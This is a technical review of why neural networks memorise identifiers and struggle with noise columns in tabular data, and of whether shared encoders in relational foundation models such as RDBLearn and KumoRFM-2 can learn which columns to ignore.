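During the first pass, the network predicts each label before that label has changed the row, so relying on a poorly estimated row raises the loss. On the second pass, the row already contains some information about the label, so the loss is lowest when the decoder uses the row at full strength.

If the identifier carries no signal, $\tau^2 = 0$ and the best weight is 0 for new records but still 1 for repeated records. The table gives the squared error at $w = 1$, as a multiple of the error from ignoring the identifier.

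| Records per identifier value | Error on training records | Error on new records with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

With one record per value, the network fits its training data perfectly and doubles its error on new data. Collecting more records doesn't change this if each one has a new value. TCP sequence numbers differ because a label stored for one packet is also correct for the rest of its flow.

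Lettich and Gupta tested the explanation by producing the same conditions during the first pass. For each batch, they updated the embedding table, ran the same examples through the network again, and only then updated the decoder. On the Amazon Electronics review dataset, the table update lowered the training loss on the same batch by 11%. But the loss on new data was 13% higher than with ordinary training, and the prediction became nearly six times as sensitive to the embedding rows. Updating the decoder first made little difference. The effect was strongest for rows with few records. This mechanism can therefore cause the problem, but Lettich and Gupta leave open how much of the full drop it explains.

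Inputs in click data can carry some signal, since some items are more popular than others. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, traced the drop on one advertising dataset, iPinYou, mainly to rare values of a single field, an IP address with 704,966 different values. Removing the field prevented the drop but lowered the AUC after one pass from 0.7498 to 0.7429, so the field carried useful information even though it also let the network memorize labels.

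### Training for more than one pass

In *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) reset the embedding table to random values at the start of every pass. This erases the stored labels, while the decoder continues to learn. Li and Lyu instead shrink the rows towards zero, more strongly for rare values. Lettich and Gupta penalise the network when its output is sensitive to rows with little data behind them. They compared all three methods on the same datasets, with these AUCs on test data:

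| Dataset | One pass | Four passes, no remedy | Four, table reset | Four, rare rows shrunk | Four, sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Electronics | 0.8523 | 0.8233 | 0.8649 | 0.8656 | 0.8754 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.6766 | 0.5097 | 0.6707 | 0.6752 | 0.6824 |
| Avazu | 0.7405 | 0.6837 | 0.7413 | 0.7501 | 0.7547 |

After four passes without a remedy, the network did barely better than guessing on MovieLens film ratings. The sensitivity penalty prevented the damage on all three datasets and also improved performance, though its best result on MovieLens came after two passes.

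Results on weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step, are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that neither it nor dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped. Li and Lyu applied weight decay only to the embedding table, with the same strength for every row, and searched a wide range of strengths. On Avazu, a dataset of advertising clicks, this kept the AUC of a simple network at about 0.758 for four passes, while without it the AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.688. On Amazon Electronics, it only slowed the fall. Weight decay can therefore work when it targets the embedding table, but using one strength for every row is not always enough.

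The problem persists in industry. *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads* (2025) describes it as a significant challenge, and *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) reports that the performance of models with many-valued inputs still often peaks after one pass through the training data.

### Why some networks cannot tell columns from mixtures

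A network memorises identifiers through its embedding tables, but numerical noise columns can cause trouble for another reason. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of all the columns.

Take a table with two columns, age $a$ and a random number $r$, and replace them with

$$u = \frac{a + r}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad v = \frac{r - a}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates the data by 45 degrees. It loses no information, since $a = (u - v)/\sqrt2$. But both new columns contain noise, and deleting either one would lose information about age. To ignore $r$, a model has to give $u$ and $v$ weights of equal size and opposite sign.

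A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if such a change makes no difference to its predictions, provided the training and test data undergo the same rotation. Gradient descent on a linear model has this property if the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training rows to the weights, so rotating the rows by a matrix $M$ also rotates the learned weights. The prediction stays the same because

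$$(Mw)\cdot(Mx) = w \cdot x.$$

The same argument works for a fully connected network if its random starting weights favour no direction, as when they are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero. Rotated starting weights are then as likely as the original ones, so the network does equally well, on average, on the original table and the mixed one. Having age in its own column therefore doesn't help the network.

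Such a network can ignore a column by setting that column's weights to zero, but finding those weights from limited data is difficult. A method that looks for one relevant column among $d$ has only $d$ candidates, and each row can rule out about half of the wrong ones. A rotation-invariant method must search every direction in $d$-dimensional space. Specifying a direction takes $d-1$ numbers, so the method typically needs a number of rows proportional to $d$.

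Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, turned this into a theorem. For every rotation-invariant algorithm, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first column exceeds a threshold, yet the algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

training examples to get its error rate down to $\epsilon$ reliably. The theorem applies to error rates below 1/8 and requires success in more than 99% of training sets.

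Ng contrasted this with L1-penalised logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, while an L2 penalty adds their squares. In the example above, a model that uses only age might have weights of 1 and 0. After the rotation, the equivalent weights are 0.71 and −0.71. Their squares still sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 1.41 instead of 1. Unlike L2, L1 therefore favours solutions that use few of the original columns.

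Ng proved that with an L1 penalty, it is enough for the number of examples to grow with $\log d$, multiplied by a polynomial in quantities such as the number of relevant columns, the size of their weights and $1/\epsilon$. The guarantee applies to logistic regression when a few columns are enough for a good model and the strength of the penalty is chosen using held-out data. It does not cover neural networks with an L1 penalty.

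In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant column, the L1 version still had a low error rate with 1,000 columns in total. The L2 version's error rate quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The worst-case lower bound shows only that a hard problem exists for each algorithm, so a particular table with noise columns may still be easy. Later papers found the same gap in less contrived problems. In *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020), the inputs are normally distributed and the label can be an exact copy of one column. One example is then enough to find that column, because no other column has the same value. For a rotation-invariant learner, the paper's lower bound on the loss reaches zero only when there are as many examples as columns. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows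 that if the labels are noisy, such learners remain at a disadvantage even with more examples than columns.

### Trees, networks and useless columns

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, looked for these effects in real tables. They compared three methods built from decision trees with four neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. They tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset. The tree-based models performed better on average, regardless of how many settings were tried.

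To find out why, they altered 15 of the datasets, each with numerical columns and two classes. They first ranked the columns by their importance to a random forest and removed the least important ones. Removing up to half of the columns hardly affected a tree-based model, and the removed columns predicted little by themselves. Many real tables therefore contain uninformative columns. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet, here a fully connected network with extra connections that skip layers. Adding columns of random noise widened the gap. FT-Transformer, which first turns each column into its own vector, was less sensitive to both changes.

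These tables had 5 to 54 columns before the researchers added noise. With thousands of rows, a random column would hardly ever appear predictive on its own, so the effect of the noise columns is unlikely to come from single-column matches like those in the 10-row table.

They then applied a random rotation to each table, so that every new column was a mixture of all the old ones. This reversed the ranking, with the ResNet first, FT-Transformer second and the tree-based models last. Only the ResNet's accuracy was unaffected. Adam, a common training method that scales the step for each weight separately, is not exactly rotation invariant, but the result suggests that the theory is a good approximation for practical networks of this type.

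The ranking reversed because rotation made the trees less accurate, not because the ResNet improved. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so mixing the columns destroys the structure it uses. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the models other than the ResNet lost less accuracy, which suggests that uninformative columns caused part of the damage. Rotation invariance is only part of the reason the trees did better before rotation, however, because some damage remained and another experiment showed that the networks also had trouble fitting labels that change abruptly as an input varies.

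### How a network can learn to drop a column

More labelled data helps even a rotation-invariant network, but slowly. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied yes-or-no labels whose probability depends on $s$ of $d$ columns, with more rows than columns and normally distributed inputs. They measured the excess risk, which is the extra loss on new data compared with the best possible predictor. It is at least of order

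$$\frac{d-1}{n}$$

for any rotation-invariant algorithm, and at most of order

$$\frac{s \log d}{n}$$

for a simple alternative. With one relevant column out of 1,000, the first expression is about 145 times the second, so without knowing the constant factors one would expect the first kind of algorithm to need roughly that many times as much data. The randomness of the labels causes the gap. If each label were the true probability instead of a yes or no, a rotation-invariant algorithm could recover the right weights exactly once it had more rows than columns.

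Ghosh and colleagues analyse an alternative with no explicit penalty, in which the regularisation comes from how the network represents its weights. It writes each weight as a product, $w_j = u_j v_j$, starts both factors at the same small value, and trains them by gradient descent. The step for $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$ and vice versa, so larger weights grow faster. A relevant column's weight can become large while the weights on noise columns are still close to zero.

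Giving each column its own embedding can also help. FT-Transformer does this for numerical columns, so age and a random number each go through their own trained function before the network mixes them, which breaks the rotation symmetry. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that very different kinds of embedding have improved tabular networks, and suggest that breaking the symmetry may be a key part of the benefit. But they did not isolate this effect, and FT-Transformer also differs from a ResNet in other ways.

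Learning one embedding for each column gives the network a convenient way to drop a noise column. If the network instead learns an embedding for each value, and the column is an identifier, it can memorise labels in those embeddings. It then needs some constraint on the embedding rows for rare values, or on how the decoder uses them.

### Noise columns in recent tabular models

The benchmark from 2022 no longer represents the best neural networks for tables. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts by in-context learning. It takes a table's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues pretrained it on about nine million artificial datasets. They generated many of these from random networks of cause and effect, choosing some variables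 as columns and another as the label. The first version was for tables with up to 1,000 training rows and 100 columns.

The developers choose the artificial datasets used in pretraining, so they can include columns that have little or nothing to do with the label. The model can then learn during pretraining how to use labelled rows to recognise such columns, instead of having to learn this from one small table.

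*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) tested the second version of TabPFN by adding shuffled copies of a table's columns. Each copy has the same values as the original column but no link to the label, so a model cannot tell from its distribution that it is noise. These columns hurt TabPFN no more than they hurt the methods it was compared with, whereas uninformative columns had been a particular weakness of the ResNet in 2022.

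Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested many more noise columns. They generated tables with 1,500 training rows and two informative columns, then added random columns until there were 512 in total. The AUC remained high and stable. They also examined the model's attention to each column with six random columns, where the AUC was 0.974. Attention was spread across the columns in the middle layers but concentrated on the two informative ones by the last layer.

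This is good evidence that a neural network can ignore hundreds of noise columns without a large training set. The task was fairly easy for a method that treats columns separately, because with 1,500 rows, even the noise column most correlated with the label would usually have a correlation below 0.1. Real tables may have many weak signals that are harder to tell from noise. The test also used ordinary random numbers, not identifiers that recur across several rows.

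The second version of TabPFN receives something like an identifier by default. According to *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025), the software adds "fingerprint" features, computed with a hash function, so that the model can distinguish duplicate rows. A hash turns data into a number that looks random, so these features should carry almost no information about the label. The model's strong results on real tables suggest that the features do little harm.

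## Why might a shared encoder be unable to learn what to ignore?

TabPFN can disregard a noise column because its input includes labelled rows from the same table. Many systems put an encoder in front of such a model and train it once for use on many tables. If the encoder receives no labels from a new table, it has to process each row without information about what the user wants to predict. An input that is noise in one table may determine the label in another, and the encoder has to use the same weights for both.

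### One weight for two domains

The smallest version of this conflict needs only one weight. A model predicts the label $y$ as $wx$, and its training data come in equal shares from two domains, A and B. In A, the attribute $x$ equals the label. In B, $x$ is noise that has nothing to do with the label. Both $x$ and $y$ have mean zero and variance 1 in each domain, so the expected squared errors are

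$$E_A = (1-w)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad E_B = 1 + w^2.$$

With separate weights, the best weight for A is 1, which gives an error of 0, and the best weight for B is 0, which gives an error of 1. The best shared weight minimises the average of the two errors. The derivative of that average is $2w - 1$, which is zero at $w = 1/2$. The error is then 0.25 in A and 1.25 in B, each 0.25 higher than with separate weights.

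More data from the same two domains would not reduce these errors, because they are already averages over the whole population. Changing the proportions of the two domains would lower the error in one and raise it in the other. If 90% of the data came from A, the best shared weight would be 0.9, which adds 0.01 to the error in A and 0.81 to the error in B.

A marker that identifies the domain removes the conflict. Let $m$ be 1 in A and 0 in B, and let the model predict $wmx$. Now $w = 1$ is right in both domains. The marker has to change how the model uses $x$, so adding it to a weighted sum is not enough, since that would only shift every prediction up or down. One hidden layer can do it. As long as $x$ stays between $-K$ and $K$, the expression

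$$\max(0,\; x - K(1-m)) - \max(0,\; -x - K(1-m))$$

equals $x$ when $m$ is 1 and zero when $m$ is 0.

The marker may not help in a third domain, C, that was absent from training. If the developers set $m = 0$ for C because it isn't A, the model ignores $x$. If they had instead built the marker to flag B, C would count as "not B" and the model would use $x$. Both versions fit the training data perfectly, so the developers can't use that data to choose between them. In this simple case, a single labelled example from C would show whether the model should use $x$ there, because $x$ is noise if it differs from the label.

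### Sharing across attributes, datasets and tasks

How much a marker helps depends on what shares the weights. ET-BERT shares weights across attributes by using one vector for each two-byte value, so the bytes for port 443 get the same vector when they occur inside a sequence number. But the developers know where each byte sits in the packet, and BERT-family models add a position vector that lets later layers distinguish the two fields. Fine-tuning on labelled packets can then teach the network to treat them differently. Sharing across attributes is therefore a poor explanation for ET-BERT's reliance on sequence numbers, which were useful for classification on a leaky split.

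Sharing an encoder across datasets is the same situation as domains A, B and C. A marker works for the datasets in the training collection, but a new dataset needs a marker that the model has already learned to interpret.

Sharing an encoder across tasks is harder still. Suppose a shoe shop wants to predict which orders will arrive late and which ones customers will return. The delivery postcode may matter only for the first prediction and the shoe size only for the second. The encoder receives the same order record for both, so it produces the same vector and can't leave out a different input for each task. Marking the column or the dataset doesn't help, because those markers are also the same for both tasks.

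Sharing an encoder is still less restrictive than sharing a whole model. In the example with one weight, the encoder could simply pass $x$ on, and each domain could have its own decoder with a weight of 1 or 0. The conflict returns when the encoder has to leave something out. Take two independent inputs with variance 1, one task whose label is $x_1$ and another whose label is $x_2$, and an encoder with a single output,

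$$z = x_1\cos\alpha + x_2\sin\alpha.$$

Even with the best linear decoder for each task, the errors are $\sin^2\alpha$ and $\cos^2\alpha$, which average 1/2 for every $\alpha$. If the encoder had two outputs, both errors could be zero.

### An encoder that combines nothing

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model*, develop this concern into an argument against trained encoders for relational databases, which consist of several tables linked by keys. A relational foundation model is a network that developers train once and then apply to unfamiliar databases with its weights fixed. One customer may have two orders and another five hundred, so an encoder $g$ first turns each customer's linked records $x_i$ into a vector of fixed length. A decoder $f$ then predicts by in-context learning:

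$$z_i = g(x_i), \qquad \hat{y} = f\big(z_{\text{new}},\, \{(z_i, y_i)\}\big).$$

The labels $y_i$ enter only in the decoder. The encoder processes one customer at a time and has no labelled examples to compare.

Xu and colleagues conclude that such an encoder should summarise values within a column but never combine columns. Their system, RDBLearn, computes the sum, mean, most common value, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each numerical column, such as the prices of a customer's orders. The result is an ordinary table in which each column comes from one original column. A model such as TabPFN can then learn from the labels which columns matter.

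This encoder has no trained weights, and Xu and colleagues prove that omitting them loses little. If a network multiplies every price by a positive weight $w$ before taking the mean, the result is $w$ times the mean price. The same holds for the other summaries, and the decoder can undo the change of scale. A weight becomes useful when it balances one column against another, which this design does not allow.

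So the encoder in RDBLearn doesn't learn what to ignore either. The decoder, which has the labels, does that instead. The case for this design depends on how much harm an encoder does by dropping or mixing columns, and the paper has a formal result about each.

### When the encoder has too few outputs

Proposition 4.2 concerns datasets with $d$ columns of continuous random values. In each dataset, a random choice of $\kappa$ columns determines the label, through a weighted sum plus a constant. The encoder stays the same for all datasets and has $r$ outputs, fewer than the number of columns. According to the proposition, exact prediction then fails with probability at least

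$$1 - \binom{r}{\kappa}\Big/\binom{d}{\kappa}.$$

Ten columns contain 45 possible pairs. If two columns are informative and the encoder keeps five, those five include both informative columns in only 10 of the 45 cases, so exact prediction fails with probability at least $1 - 10/45 \approx 0.78$. Even if the encoder keeps nine columns, it fails 20% of the time.

Without the encoder, four labelled examples are enough to identify the right pair. For each of the 45 pairs, the decoder can use three examples to solve for the two weights and the constant, then check the answer on the fourth. The right pair always passes, and a wrong pair passes with probability zero.

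The proof relies on the claim that $r$ outputs can reconstruct at most $r$ columns, which is false for arbitrary functions. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.27 and 0.81 gives 0.2871, from which a decoder can recover both numbers. The same method can pack ten columns into five outputs, or into one, without losing information. The proposition covers "any possible" encoder and states no condition that excludes encoders like this, so it is too strong as written.

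Requiring the encoder to be Lipschitz is enough to repair the argument. This means that a small change in the encoder's input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Interleaving is not Lipschitz. If the second number is 0.81 and the first rises from 0.49999 to 0.5, the interleaved number jumps from about 0.489 to 0.580. At almost every point, a Lipschitz encoder with five outputs can respond to at most five independent directions of change in its ten inputs, so at most five columns are recoverable there. Ordinary neural networks are Lipschitz on inputs of limited size, so the figure of 0.78 holds for them.

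In a November follow-up, *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a version of this point. They note that a single number can hold a whole set of values if the summary function can have arbitrary jumps, but that this isn't feasible in practice.

The proposition also shows that some error remains, but not how large it is. It applies to column-by-column summaries as much as to trained encoders. If a customer has 100 orders with 20 numerical columns each, RDBLearn reduces 2,000 values to 120. The November paper accepts that every encoder that loses information fails in some cases, whether or not it has trained weights. It argues that what matters is how often those cases occur in real databases, which is hard to measure.

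### When the encoder keeps everything but mixes it

In Proposition 4.3, the encoder has as many outputs as there are columns and must be invertible, so it loses no information. All values lie between 0 and 1, and both the encoder and its inverse are Lipschitz. The proposition concerns how quickly the squared error falls as the number of labelled examples $n$ grows.

With the original columns, the proposition gives a rate of $n^{-2/\kappa}$ for any label that is a Lipschitz function of $\kappa$ columns. With the worst reversible encoder, the rate is $n^{-2/d}$, even if the label is just a copy of one column. For 10,000 examples and one informative column out of ten, these rates are

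$$10{,}000^{-2} = 10^{-8} \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000^{-2/10} \approx 0.16,$$

up to constant factors. A million examples would only reduce the second figure to about 0.06.

The gap comes from how far apart the examples are. A simple decoder finds the training example closest to the new one and copies its label. If 10,000 points lie along a line of length 1, the closest is typically about 1/10,000 away, a squared distance of $10^{-8}$. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the closest of 10,000 points is roughly 0.4 away, a squared distance of 0.16. A decoder that can identify the relevant column can measure distance along that column alone. But an unknown encoder may have spread the column over all ten dimensions in a complicated way, so the decoder has to find an example that is close in every dimension.

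The proof of the first rate has a gap for small $\kappa$. The decoder has to find the right column before it can use it, and Xu and colleagues bound the cost of a wrong choice by a term of order

$$\sqrt{\log\tbinom{d}{\kappa}\big/n}.$$

The proposition omits this as a smaller term, but it is smaller only when $\kappa$ is greater than 4. In the example the term is about 0.015, so the argument guarantees an error of that order rather than $10^{-8}$. The contrast still holds if the label is a copy of one column, because a single labelled example then shows which column matches.

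More important, 0.16 is the error for the worst possible encoder, not a trained one. The proposition fixes the decoder first and then picks the reversible encoder that gives it the largest error. Developers usually train the two together, so the decoder can learn to undo what the encoder does, at least on data like the training data. Many encoders would also cause far less error. If an encoder only mixes the ten columns linearly, the copied column is a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant, and eleven labelled examples are enough to find the weights and the constant exactly. In the worst case, the rate above implies that reducing the error to 0.01 would take about ten billion examples.

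Xu and colleagues accept that an encoder that mixes columns can help on new tasks that resemble the pretraining data. They worry that on other data, the encoder's outputs may fall outside what the decoder was trained on, so that the encoder in effect becomes an unknown transformation. This is plausible, but the proposition gives no way to tell how close a real encoder comes to the worst case on unfamiliar data.

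They also ran a simulation with a milder encoder, a small reversible network with random weights placed in front of TabPFN. When every column was informative, the encoder's mixing made no appreciable difference. As they added useless columns, the encoder reduced accuracy by a growing amount. Adding informative columns instead made the task harder, but the encoder still made little difference. This fits the earlier finding that rotating a table hurts most when it contains uninformative columns. However, the simulation covers only the unfamiliar case, because TabPFN had not been trained to work with that encoder.

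### Column names as markers

In both propositions, the encoder has no way to tell in advance which columns are likely to matter. Real columns have names, and a name is a marker that can carry over to a new database. In *Universal Encoders for Modular Relational Deep Learning*, Peleška and Šír (2026) built an encoder that uses these names and shared it across every table in up to 17 databases, always leaving out the one they were testing on. For each column of a row, the encoder adds five vectors, which represent the value, the column's name, the table's name, the column's statistics and whether the value is missing. The statistics include the mean and quartiles of a numerical column and the number of distinct values in a categorical one. A transformer then combines the columns into one vector of 512 numbers for the row. None of the databases has that many data columns, so a shortage of outputs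 is unlikely to be the problem for a single row.

The encoder receives no information about the order of the columns, so names and statistics must serve as the marker $m$. This could solve the problem of domain C. If "session token" columns with huge numbers of distinct values were useless throughout pretraining, the encoder can learn to give them little weight, and a similar name in a new database will have a similar vector. But a name like "attr_17" doesn't describe the column's contents, so the encoder can use only the column's statistics.

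A column's name indicates its usual role, which may differ from its role in a given task. The shoe shop's postcode column has the same name whether the shop wants to predict late deliveries or returns. None of the five vectors represents the task, so the encoder's output is the same for both. To fix this, developers would also have to give the encoder a description of the task. Even across databases, how much the names contribute is unclear, because Peleška and Šír leave tests that remove the names and statistics one at a time to future work.

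Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that no descriptions are available. They concede that their design would be the wrong one if, for example, the documentation stated that the label depends on the product of two columns. In the November paper, a language-model agent reads the documentation before any encoding and adds columns that look useful, such as that product. The encoder passes these columns on unchanged, and the decoder uses the labelled examples to determine whether they help. Names and descriptions can therefore be useful without a trained encoder.

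### When columns keep their roles

The example with one weight leaves out the main reason for sharing, which is that each domain may have little data of its own. Suppose the right weight for an input with variance 1 varies between domains with variance $\tau^2$, and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A weight estimated from $n$ examples in one domain adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error. The best shared weight, estimated from a great many domains, adds about $\tau^2$ on average. Sharing is therefore better when

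$$\tau^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

When $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the input's role is fairly stable across domains ($\tau^2 = 0.01$), sharing works better as long as each domain has fewer than about 100 examples. If the right weight is 1 in half of the domains and 0 in the other half, $\tau^2$ is 0.25, and sharing works better only when each domain has fewer than about four examples.

Proposition 4.2 rules out this benefit because it assumes the informative columns are chosen uniformly at random, so every column is equally likely to be informative. If the two informative columns always came from the same six, an encoder that passed on five of those six would fail in a third of cases instead of 78%. Real databases probably fall between these two cases, because some columns, such as the time since a customer's last purchase, are useful for many predictions about customers, while others, such as an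 arbitrary record number, are useful for very few.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRFM*, show that pretraining a shared encoder can be worthwhile. They pretrained one on synthetic databases, with a frozen tabular model as the decoder, and report a better average rank than the systems they compared it with. In earlier synthetic databases, labels depended on fixed attributes of nearby records, so past events carried little information about the label. Chen and colleagues argue that models pretrained on this data learned to ignore past events, which matter a great deal in many real tasks, such as predicting whether a customer will stop buying.

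If this diagnosis is right, shared weights can learn to ignore an input that is useless throughout pretraining. The difficulty arises when a new database gives that input a different role after the weights have stopped changing.

### Labels in the encoder's input

The propositions also depend on the encoder having no labels. *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model from the company Kumo that drops this restriction by inserting the known labels of the context examples into the tables before encoding any rows. Attention then runs both across the columns of a row and down the rows of a column, so the encoder can compare a column with the labels and give it more or less weight.

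The encoder now computes $g(x_i, D)$, where $D$ is the set of labelled examples, instead of $g(x_i)$. Neither proposition covers such an encoder. The shoe shop's two tasks come with different labels, so the same weights can turn one order record into two different vectors, one that preserves the postcode and one that preserves the shoe size. Hudovernik and colleagues credit this design for their finding that accuracy stays nearly constant as they add noise columns. However, a database can't store one set of vectors and reuse it for every task.

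They also argue against never combining columns. Suppose each customer has two linked records, each with two yes-or-no columns, and the label is positive if at least one record has a yes in both columns.

| | First record (A, B) | Second record (A, B) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Positive |
| Customer 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Negative |

For both customers, column A contains one 1 and one 0, and so does column B. Any column-by-column summary that ignores the order of the records is therefore the same for both, and no decoder can use it to tell the customers apart. On data like this, models with column-wise encoders performed at chance, while KumoRFM-2 separated the classes perfectly.

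In their November paper, Xu and colleagues reply that a table with many columns has too many possible combinations for any encoder to keep. Twenty columns make 190 pairs, and which pair matters depends on the task. This is a good argument against a trained encoder that doesn't use labels, but a weaker one against KumoRFM-2, which can use the labels to look for the right pair. Xu and colleagues also point out that column-wise summaries can sometimes approximate a rule about a pair of columns. For example, a customer with many 1s in both columns is more likely to have a record with a 1 in both, and the decoder can combine the two counts.

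### What local labels can reveal

Some encoders receive only local labels, which are earlier labels from records linked to the current one. For a new order, these might show whether the same customer's previous orders arrived late. In *Parameter-Free Encoders Remain Viable for RDB Foundation Models*, Xu and Wipf (2026) ask whether an encoder can learn which columns to ignore from such labels alone. Their July result reappears in the November paper as Proposition B.2.

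Take any set of linked records that includes at least one earlier label. The proposition states that the rest of the database and the labels can always follow a distribution with two properties. Some set of columns $S$ fully determines every label, while all other columns are irrelevant. And the local labels reveal nothing about which columns belong to $S$:

$$P(S \mid \text{records and local labels}) = P(S \mid \text{records}).$$

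The proof uses parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Suppose either column A or column B determines the labels. An order's label is 1 if the relevant column contains an odd number of 1s among the order's linked records, and 0 otherwise. The encoder receives one earlier order, whose label is 1, and two of that order's three linked records. Column A is 1 in both of these records, while column B is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If there were no third record, B would have to determine the label, because A's count is even.

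The third record is too many links away to be in the encoder's input. If it has a 1 in column A and a 0 in column B, both columns have an odd count, and both rules give the label 1. The proof arranges the records outside the encoder's input so that the two rules always agree on the earlier labels but can still disagree on the new order.

This shows that local labels sometimes can't identify the useful columns, but not that they usually fail. Both papers say the result does not strictly rule out a benefit from trained encoders. Parity is an extreme choice because a single missing record can reverse the label. With most ordinary rules, such as a threshold on an average, seeing most of the records would give a good idea of the answer.

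A few local labels can be very informative when the rule is simple. If the label copies one of ten yes-or-no columns and the other nine are independent coin tosses, the chance that any wrong column matches the label in all ten of ten examples is below 1%. But local examples are rarely this varied. If a customer's orders have always gone to the same postcode and always arrived on time, ten orders reveal little more about the postcode's role than one does.

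There may also be no local labels to use. Chen and colleagues found none in 74.3% of the inputs for a task predicting clinical trial outcomes. They reduced this to 1.7% by having a language-model agent add links between trials with the same sponsor, condition or treatment. In two motor-racing tasks, about 95% of the drivers had an earlier label of their own, compared with 48% of users in a task about ad clicks.

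A local label can help with a prediction even if it doesn't reveal which columns matter. Chen and colleagues measured how much an entity's last label reduces uncertainty about its next one, once its recent activity is known. The reduction was 22.6% for whether a racing driver would finish in the top three, but only 1.5% for the clicks. How a label should be used as an input can also vary, since linked records tend to have the same label in some databases and opposite labels in others. Xu and Wipf prove that a fixed model with only local labels may therefore do no better than chance on a task that a model trained on that database could solve perfectly.

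Proposition B.2 mostly does not apply to the design of KumoRFM-2, because its encoder has access to labelled examples from across the database as well as local ones. In their November paper, Xu and colleagues argue that in the parity example, it would still be impossible to identify the useful columns by looking at one table at a time, which is how KumoRFM-2 begins. They do not analyse its later stages, where the model combines information across tables and labelled examples.

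## What do experiments with shared encoders show?

If a fixed encoder cannot identify which columns matter, then an encoder that never combines columns should do at least as well on unfamiliar databases as one with trained weights. In most published comparisons it does. But these studies compare whole systems, which also differ in their decoders, training data and choice of labelled examples. There is much less evidence on whether a trained shared encoder can ignore a useless column.

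### How RDBLearn turns a database into one table

Suppose a shop has tables of customers, orders and products, and wants to predict which customers will stop buying. For each customer, Xu and colleagues' system, RDBLearn, starts with the customer's row and gathers all rows up to two or three links away, except those dated after the moment of the prediction.

RDBLearn then picks one column, such as product weight, and one path of links that leads to it, here from customer to orders to products. It copies each product's weight to the orders for that product, then computes a summary, such as the mean, over the customer's orders. If the products weigh 1, 2 and 6 kg, the mean is 3 kg. RDBLearn repeats this for every summary, column and path, and adds each result to the customer's row as a new column. If the database also records which products a customer has reviewed, their weights go into separate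 columns from those of the products bought.

For categorical columns, the summaries are counts and the most common value. RDBLearn ignores text and converts dates into time differences so that the decoder doesn't receive unfamiliar dates. TabPFN or a similar model then receives up to 10,000 labelled rows of the resulting table.

The last section explained why a weight on a single summary is unnecessary. The same reasoning works over several links. An ordinary graph network updates the number $\mu_v$ stored at row $v$ by

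$$\mu_v \leftarrow \sigma\big(w_0\,\mu_v + \text{agg}\{w\,\mu_u\}\big),$$

where $u$ runs over the linked rows, agg is a summary such as the mean, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The weights matter if both terms are nonzero, because $w_0/w$ then controls how much a row's own value counts relative to its neighbours'.

In RDBLearn's design, one of the two terms is always zero. RDBLearn uses only one column at a time, all rows in other tables start at zero, and a path visits each table at most once. A row therefore has either its own value or values from its neighbours, but not both. If the remaining weight is positive, it only rescales the result, as it does with a single summary. When the values reach the customer, the weights have combined into one scale factor, which the decoder removes by normalising its columns. A negative weight would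 turn a maximum into a minimum, but RDBLearn already computes both.

### Scores on unfamiliar databases

RelBench is a public collection of relational databases with prediction tasks, such as whether a clinical trial will achieve its main goal. Xu and colleagues used eight of its yes-or-no tasks, leaving out two databases where they suspected the inputs leaked the answers.

They compared RDBLearn with three relational foundation models: Griffin, the Relational Transformer and KumoRFM, the predecessor of KumoRFM-2. They also built RandGNN, which passes the linked rows through a graph network with random weights and gives the output to the same kind of tabular model that RDBLearn uses. RandGNN mixes columns but has no trained encoder. RelGT, which has the same encoder design as KumoRFM, trains separately on each task. The mean AUCs, multiplied by 100, were:

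| System | Encoder | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RelGT | Trained on each task | 75.34 |
| RDBLearn | Column-wise, no weights | 74.81 |
| KumoRFM | Trained, shared | 72.72 |
| RandGNN | Random weights, mixes columns | 70.02 |
| Relational Transformer | Trained, shared | 69.69 |
| Griffin | Trained, shared | 66.68 |

RDBLearn scored higher than KumoRFM on all eight tasks, although two of them account for about 60% of the total difference. Griffin and the Relational Transformer did worse even though their pretraining included the RelBench databases.

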